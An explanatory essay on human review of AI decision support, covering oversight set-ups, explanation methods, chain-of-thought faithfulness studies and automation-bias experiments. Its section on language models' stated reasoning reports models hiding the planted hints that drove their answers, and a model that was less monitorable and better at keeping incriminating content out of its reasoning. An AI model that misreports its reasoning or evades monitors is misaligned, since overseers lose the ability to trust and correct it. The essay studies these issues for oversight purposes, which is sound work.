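# Human review of AI decision support: its limits, the safeguards around it, and who answers when they fail

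## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution an automated process needs before it can produce a result. In debates about AI, the phrase usually refers to decision support, in which an AI system produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that informs a decision a person formally makes. For example, a judge may read a computed risk score before ruling on parole, or a bank employee may see an estimate of default risk before granting a loan. The person who receives the output and may accept, change or reject it is called the operator or reviewer.

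Many rules for AI in medicine, welfare, credit and policing rely on keeping a human in the loop. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Doubts about the operator's position are much older. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had very heavy responsibility but very little to do. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that the more advanced an automated control system is, the more may depend on the person who runs it.

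### Four kinds of work a machine can take over

The phrase "the AI advises and a person decides" does not specify how much of the work the AI does before the person decides. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided that work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out.

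When a bank receives a loan application, a program can gather the applicant's income records and repayment history, analyse them to estimate the probability of default, use the estimate to choose whether to lend, and act on that choice by sending the letter or releasing the money. Each of these four functions can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. For example, a bank might automate all of the gathering and leave all of the choosing to its staff.

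Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge such a mix mainly by its effect on human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the cost of bad outcomes. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the framework's levels of automation predict much about how people perform, or help anyone design a complex system. The four functions are still useful for describing which part of a decision the machine has taken over, but it takes experiments to find out how well people then cope.

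Most decision support gathers and analyses evidence and also does some of the choosing, and how much of the choosing it does matters a great deal. A loan officer who sees a 12% risk of default still has to work out whether the bank should accept that risk, whereas one who sees "refuse" has only to agree or object. An AI in an analysis role gathers, sorts or summarises evidence but neither recommends nor decides. A risk score is a borderline case, since a high enough number works as a recommendation.

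### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position in a decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on whether an output would take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If outputs take effect by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is on the loop, and the role is more like a switch. A person who gets no prompt from the system and cannot intervene is out of the loop.

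A small change in procedure can move a person from being in the loop to being on it. A loan officer is in the loop if a refusal letter waits for her approval, and on the loop if the letter goes out at five o'clock unless she objects. These two procedures are adjacent steps on an older scale of automation levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind. Timing also matters, because a supervisor who reads last week's logs can change how the system treats next week's applicants, but the review comes too late for those already refused.

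Drawing on EU guidelines from 2019, *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in command" for people who keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

This usage is not settled. Suppose the loan officer must click "approve" before any letter goes out, and her only other option is to halt the process. For Baum and Laux she is in the loop, because nothing happens without her click. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would put her close to "on the loop", because her click has no influence on what the letter contains. A bank may therefore say truthfully that it keeps a human in the loop while telling its customers almost nothing about what that person can do.

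Baum and Laux also distinguish taking part in a decision process from overseeing it. For them, an overseer has the preparation and the position to monitor the system and step in when necessary, and repeatedly clicking "approve" doesn't make someone an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using an example from radiology. A radiologist who reads a head scan with the help of an AI tool is doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses is overseeing it. In much decision support, one person does both jobs. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable but warn that the person who runs a process may lack the distance to check it.

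### Three set-ups for one loan

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by what the human's input can change. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that, at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, here the human, and continues with the answer. They count a question as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs. They assume the human can always halt everything, but that power doesn't make a question real.

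Now suppose someone with a short credit history applies to borrow €8,000.

In the simplest set-up, trivial monitoring, the program outputs "refuse" and the loan officer can let the refusal go out or stop it, but she can't turn it into an offer. The program takes no input from her that could affect its calculation, so the result is the same whatever she thinks.

With endpoint action, the program finishes its work before a person decides. The officer sees a 12% risk of default and can lend the full sum, lend half, or refuse. She answers exactly one real question, at the end, and her answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.

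In involved interaction, the officer and the program exchange input throughout. For example, the program shows that the credit history is too short and prompts the officer for a substitute. She enters two years of rent payments. The program recalculates and prompts her to indicate whether the applicant's postcode is relevant. She answers no, notices that an earlier estimate relied on it, and has the program redo that step. The exchange includes several real questions, and their number is not fixed in advance. In mathematics, this is called a Turing reduction.

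A fixed questionnaire falls in between. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, a little over a million. A loan officer could easily answer twenty questions but could not use a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues give the example themselves to show that the mathematics leaves out human limits.

Each set-up tends to fail in its own way. Trivial monitoring leaves the person idle, which makes fatigue and automation bias more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Chiodo and colleagues classify Uber's fatal test-car crash of March 2018 as a case of trivial monitoring, though the fit is slightly loose because the driver could brake and steer. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Its system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds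 before impact, predicted a collision at 1.5 seconds, and warned the driver at 0.2 seconds, which is about the time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

Endpoint action makes everything depend on one moment and one message. The fire alarm at Notre-Dame in April 2019 had this structure, although it involved no AI. The system reported "fire" without the exact location to an employee on his third day on the job. A guard climbed the wrong staircase, in the adjacent building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

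Involved interaction gives the person the most influence, and Chiodo and colleagues want the law to push companies towards it, with endpoint action as the minimum. They concede that once the officer and the program have shaped each other's steps, it becomes very hard to work out whose contribution caused an error. Their formal argument shows that the officer's answers can change the result, but finding out whether they improve it would take measurement. They also note that many small exchanges may add up to very little influence.

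A human can also do less in practice than the set-up allows. If the bank offers its officer three options but she looks only at the score, a one-line program could replace her, and the set-up has become trivial monitoring even though it looked like endpoint action.

### What the person needs in order to be of any use

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look beyond the set-ups to the person who oversees the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call someone effective in the role if and only if four conditions hold.

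- **Power to intervene** ("causal power"): the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is what they call a pseudo-option. So is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Understanding** ("epistemic access"): the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
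- **Self-control**: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job dull enough that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due weight.

A reviewer's intentions can fall short even without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must find the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI's ranking, two duties that can conflict. They also suspect that accountability can backfire, because an employee who has to file a report after every override (a decision to depart from the AI's output) may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a workshop-based study, builds on the same four conditions. It suggests that designers may be unable to stop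 people with bad intentions but can at least make the work satisfying enough to encourage good ones.

Sterz and colleagues hold that power, understanding and self-control are exactly what make a person morally responsible, so they can define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if the loan officer had no way of knowing that a score was wrong, she was not morally responsible for failing to correct it, even if she signed off on the decision. Several parties, including the bank, can also be responsible at once. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this account directly to the law, which has its own tests of whether a human review was meaningful.

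*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a research seminar held in 2025, adopts all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or understanding is enough for a given job, so their definition is more useful for identifying a hopeless arrangement than for certifying a good one. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They worry most about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

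### Four parties and a benefits office

The operator is only one of the parties involved. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The provider is the company or body that develops the system or puts it on the market. Under the AI Act, as Langer and colleagues summarise it, the provider determines suitable oversight measures, and the deployer assigns the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The proponent is whoever proposed, approved or sold the use of the system. That may be an official, an executive, the deployer or the provider, so the roles can overlap.

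In a hypothetical example, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month. It has bought an AI system that reads each claim and labels it "pay" or "refuse". A caseworker sees the label, can open the file and override the label, and signs the decision. The caseworker is the operator, the office is the deployer, and the company that sold the system is the provider. The proponents might include the minister who announced the scheme, the director who approved it, and the provider.

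The AI is right in 95% of cases, which leaves 500 wrong labels every month. When a label appears on the screen, nobody knows whether it is one of the 500. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of these errors would deny money to people entitled to it and how many would pay people who are not. A caseworker who signs everything without reading it will be right 95% of the time, and she is unlikely to learn in her ordinary work which decisions were wrong.

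This office's caseworkers are formally in the loop, since no decision goes out without a signature, and the set-up is endpoint action, since they can change the result. But they may still not understand enough to find the wrong labels in the time they have.

A stricter proposal than "a person decides" would restrict an AI to analysis wherever nobody can rationalise its output, meaning give reasons for it that another person can check. Reasons invented afterwards don't count. The benefits system would stop labelling claims "pay" or "refuse" and might instead list missing documents and conflicting entries for the caseworker to look into. The office would use other safeguards to mitigate the remaining errors, and would monitor whether the caseworker still catches mistakes as the months go by. When the safeguards fail and someone wrongly loses a benefit, the minister, the director and the company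 would have to answer for it, because they chose to rely on the system and the caseworker did not.

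## When can an AI output not be rationalised?

In everyday use, "rationalise" can also mean making up reasons afterwards for a decision made on grounds the person couldn't name, which is nearly the opposite of giving checkable reasons. Researchers who study language models call this "post-hoc rationalisation", and much of their work is about detecting it. By contrast, a caseworker who refuses a claim and points to a payslip above the income limit has given a checkable reason, because a colleague can open the file and look at the payslip.

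It also matters whether the reasons are about the claim or the program. A caseworker who asks why the system labelled a claim "refuse" may want to know what in the file justifies a refusal, or what led the program to that label. A payslip in the file can settle the claim even if the program never used it, but then it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the program's next label.

### Where the opacity comes from

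*How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep the systems' workings secret, the people who need to understand them may lack the technical knowledge, or the opacity may arise from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates.

The benefits office could deal with secrecy by requiring disclosure in the contract, and with ignorance by training its staff or hiring an expert. Neither helps much with scale. Even if the office obtained every number inside a large neural network and hired the engineer who built it, it could still be unable to explain why the output for this claim was "refuse".

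People can easily mistake a secret model for a complex one. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that, judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if the company published it. A buyer who is told that a system is too complex to explain should check whether the seller has only chosen not to explain it.

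### How a feature-attribution explanation is made

When a model is too large to read, a common remedy is feature attribution, a calculation that assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. For the loan applicant with a 12% estimated risk of default, the method needs a baseline, such as the model's average estimate for past applicants, which is 8%. It then divides the gap of 4 percentage points among the inputs.

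Integrated Gradients, one widely used method, moves from the baseline to the applicant in small steps and adds up how much each input shifts the estimate along the way. SHAP, another, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It swaps inputs in and out in many combinations and averages the effect of each. The loan officer might see +3 points for a short credit history, +2 for existing debt and −1 for income. The shares always add up to the gap, a property called completeness:

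sum of attributions = output for this case − average output over the baseline

These numbers don't show that less debt would mean a lower risk score, though the officer may read them that way. Suppose debt is the only input, the baseline is an applicant with no debt who scores 8%, and the current applicant owes €3,000 and scores 12%. Debt is then assigned the full difference of +4 points, however the score changes between €0 and €3,000. In one possible model, the score rises steadily with debt, so repaying €500 would lower it. In another, the score rises to 14% at €2,000 and then falls steadily to 12% at €3,000, so repaying €500 would raise it to 13%.

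*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, meaning that when a model adds up separate effects, the method scores each effect on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions is not guaranteed to beat random guessing about what happens when an input changes. This is a worst-case result, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. It cites a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem rules out.

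The proposed alternative is simply to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. The officer can enter €2,500 of debt and see whether the output changes. This gives her a checkable fact about the model, though it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

Rudin's complaint covers any explanation that a second model supplies. If the second model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and the operator can't tell which cases those are. It may also reach the same predictions by a different route. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond the correlation between race and things like age and criminal history.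 (A tool can still treat groups unequally without using race, but that is a different charge and needs different evidence.)

### A model short enough to read

Rudin recommends using a model that needs no separate explanation. Her best-known example is a short rule that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

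A judge can quickly see what is wrong with these rules. They predict arrest for every 19-year-old man who comes before the court, and they leave out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves that out too, but many judges may not know it. Short models also leave fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of 130-item surveys will contain at least one error.

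Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as ages and prior offences, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. No one has built a three-rule model that can interpret a claimant's letter. Even with CORELS, the judge can check only that someone applied the rules correctly, and the prediction of whether the defendant will be arrested is still a guess.

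### What a language model's stated reasoning is worth

Large language models seem to explain their own outputs. They give reasons in fluent prose, and many write a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to remove a stated reason and see if the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar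 test of six mostly smaller models on 150 questions, in which the answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts the models had cited.

These figures can understate the share of reasons that were genuine, because a reason may have counted even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer. If five symptoms all point to the same diagnosis, a good doctor would keep that diagnosis after losing any one of them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps can only give a lower bound. The same problem may explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts and add the medical language later, but easy questions tend to have redundant clues, and that alone could produce the pattern.

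Planted hints make for a cleaner test because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. The other two models' explanations almost never did, so a doctor reading them would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

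Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this on a larger scale, with 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among the answers that a hint had changed, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A separate keyword count found acknowledgements in roughly 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. That gap matters for human review because an operator with twenty cases to get through will probably read only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain, though, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall figures up to 12.9 points apart.

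Hints are also artificial, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning them. However, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found post-hoc rationalisation on realistic prompts without planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models. Task difficulty also seems to matter. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and continues producing text.

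The best evidence *for* stated reasoning comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. So they had a model judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

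(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the score is 8/30, or about 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ran from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also scored higher than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that stated reasoning is pure invention.

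Mayne and colleagues show that explanations are informative on average, but between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. Someone who read only the original answer would have had no reason to doubt the principle. A reviewer who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

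None of these studies tested the newest systems, which aren't necessarily easier to read. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that someone reading its chain of thought was less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra was better able to control what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

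Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation without expressing it as text. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read at all.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

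Research so far gives little reason to think that imperfect explanations help operators spot errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that explanations make people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it is correct. It also notes that people struggle to interpret information about a model's uncertainty, so adding a confidence figure is not an easy fix.

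A convincing text is a poor guide, as a small study by Afolabi and colleagues illustrates. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 real patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the study doesn't measure reliance directly, but it suggests that readers who can't check an answer's content judge it by how it is written.

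Explanations are likely to help when they make an output quick to check. A caseworker who reads "refuse: the pattern of this application indicates ineligibility" can only believe it or redo the whole assessment. If she reads "refuse: income of €2,140 exceeds the €2,000 limit, see the March payslip", she can open the payslip and discover in a minute that the €2,140 includes a one-off repayment of travel expenses. The reference to the payslip is what helps her, and a longer or more eloquent explanation without one would probably just make the recommendation more persuasive.

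### Is proven accuracy enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Trials showed that both drugs work, which is enough for most patients. Defenders of unexplained AI in medicine argue that software should not face a stricter rule than these drugs did.

They can also point to the damage that plausible explanations have done. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If an opaque system finds more tumours than a readable one, insisting on the readable one leads to avoidable deaths, and some authors have called that insistence a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer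 systems they can interpret even if those systems are less accurate, and that designers should take this preference into account. That seems a weak reply if the preference is the mistake. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

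The argument from accuracy is a good one for the kinds of cases on which someone has tested the system, but it is weaker for rare cases. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims come from foster carers, whose income follows unusual rules, and the system gets 60 of them wrong. Its overall accuracy can still be 95%, with the other 440 errors spread over 9,900 ordinary claims. A validation sample of 1,000 claims would include about ten foster carers, and the six errors among them would go unnoticed in a total of fifty unless someone counted that group separately.

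Changed conditions are harder still, because the patterns a model relies on may change, while a drug's chemistry does not. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. Such a model can score well until a hospital buys new equipment. In a benefits office, a change in the law can immediately make last year's patterns wrong.

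Another neural network, trained on pneumonia records, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have killed people. Defenders of the accuracy argument fairly reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the error would lie in using it for a question nobody had tested. They propose validating each use separately, on data from several places, and continuing to audit after deployment.

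Validating a system's accuracy can justify using it without an explanation of its outputs, but the operator still can't tell which labels are wrong. An office that relies on this validation is relying on its testers, and it shouldn't present the caseworker's signature as an additional check.

### A working test for a checkable output

An output is checkable if the operator can test it, in the time available, against evidence other than the output itself. This depends on what evidence would show her that the output was wrong and how long she would need to examine it. If each caseworker at the benefits office handles 500 claims in a month of 160 working hours, she has about 19 minutes for all her work on a claim, including checking the output.

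**A cited document** usually passes. If the system reports that a tenancy agreement on page 14 gives a rent of €650, the caseworker can turn to that page. She needs to confirm that the document exists, gives that figure and belongs to this claimant, which might take two minutes. A citation to a 300-page file with no page number would fail because it would take too long to check. The check covers only what the system cited, so she also needs a way to search the file herself for anything it missed, such as a newer tenancy agreement.

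**A bare risk score** can't be rationalised. Sargeant and colleagues observe that in credit and reoffending decisions, no ground truth exists yet when the operator decides, because the event hasn't happened and may never happen. A loan officer can verify the income and debts that went into a 12% default risk score, but not the 12% itself. Even a later default wouldn't prove the score wrong, since about 12 in every 100 such borrowers would be expected to default if it were right. An analyst can test the scores in bulk by checking whether roughly 120 of 1,000 borrowers with that score default, although applicants whom the bank refused will be missing from the count. This is a worthwhile test of the system, but the officer can't perform it on the single case in front of her.

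**A fluent recommendation** can sometimes be rationalised and sometimes not, and it is the easiest output to misjudge. The accompanying reasoning isn't independent evidence, because it came from the same system. A second model's agreement isn't much better if both models learned from similar data. The caseworker can cross out every statement she can't trace to the file or the rules, then check whether the rest still supports the conclusion. For example, the system might recommend refusal because the claimant "moved in March, received three irregular deposits and appears to have undeclared work". The move and the deposits are in the file. The undeclared work is an inference, and the money could just as well have come from a sister. The move and the deposits would justify a phone call to the claimant, but not a refusal.

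## How often do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Operators can only catch an error if they look for it, and they have little reason to look when a system is usually right. This often leads to automation bias, which the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described in 1996 as using automation in place of vigilant information-seeking.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output. For example, a caseworker might sign a refusal because the system labelled the case "refuse", even though the payslip in the file shows an income below the limit. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The caseworker might miss a second tenancy agreement, for instance, because the system's list of conflicting documents is empty.

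*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum commentary, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they could have checked the information that revealed the fault.

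People also make mistakes without machines, so a wrong decision isn't proof of automation bias. The most useful experiments therefore measure how well people do the same task unaided.

### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system breaking down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

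Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers had edited these to control how often they were wrong. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a visualisation of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

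Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes the operator think independently, and the researchers expected it to help.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. With two possible answers, guessing would have scored about 50%. Participants still rejected some of the AI's recommendations, since accepting all of them in the last block would have scored zero. The people who judged first gave unaided answers, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the AI than they would have done without it.

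Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Anyone who had worked out that the last ten recommendations were all wrong could have scored 100% on those ten by reversing them.

Judging before seeing the recommendation brought no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

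The confidence ratings may help explain why someone would form her own opinion and then abandon it for a wrong one. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial classifications, although those classifications were no less accurate than before, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

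The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. Participants worked in a quiet laboratory on one small part of a diagnosis, with almost no other information about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. The results in the last block could have come from either the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures, and the study can't distinguish between them. Real systems also rarely drop to 0% accuracy. A fuller patient record would probably make errors easier to catch, while fatigue and subtler faults would make them harder to catch, so it isn't clear whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low.

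### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiology has the longest run of similar experiments. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The suggestions, supposedly from an AI, were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

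| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected some effect on less experienced radiologists but was surprised that the veterans were affected too, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The study included only five veterans. It also compared readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, with no unaided readings of the same mammograms, so the gap combines the harm from bad suggestions with the help from good ones. The table therefore does not show that AI reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 percentage points.

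Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

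An AI's omissions may be harder to guard against. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. For cancers the tool had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those cases.

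When the tool raised a false alarm, the same readers did better with it than alone. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and only two did so with it, although the tool had placed three marks on the image. The marks had low suspicion scores, 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

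When the tool misses a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if the tool weren't there, whereas a false alarm directs her to a place she can examine. False alarms are still a risk, as the aneurysm readings show. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often it is wrong and what it adds when it is right. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening by two readers or screening with AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening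 rounds were no more common with AI support, within the trial's preset margin. So radiologists can be prone to automation bias and still find more cancers with AI than without it.

### Would any bad advice do the same?

Training people in the weaknesses of AI seems an obvious remedy. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group recommendations without errors and planted errors in three of the other group's six.

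Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. The doctors didn't have to consult the recommendations, and they had conventional resources available.

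Zwaan and colleagues object that bad information misleads doctors whatever its source, which is a fair criticism of the trial's title. Qazi and colleagues compared good and bad advice from a language model, so they showed that errors in the advice do damage. To show that people defer to a *machine*, they would have needed another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

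In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Across three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had just made them more alert to this kind of bias.

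The objection that people struggle with wrong advice from any source matters less for human review than for choosing a remedy. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off because a bad textbook would also have misled the doctor. An AI system also advises on every case, and the same fault can reach every operator who uses it, unlike a colleague's bad tip. But if people do struggle with wrong advice in general, teaching them to distrust computers won't solve the problem.

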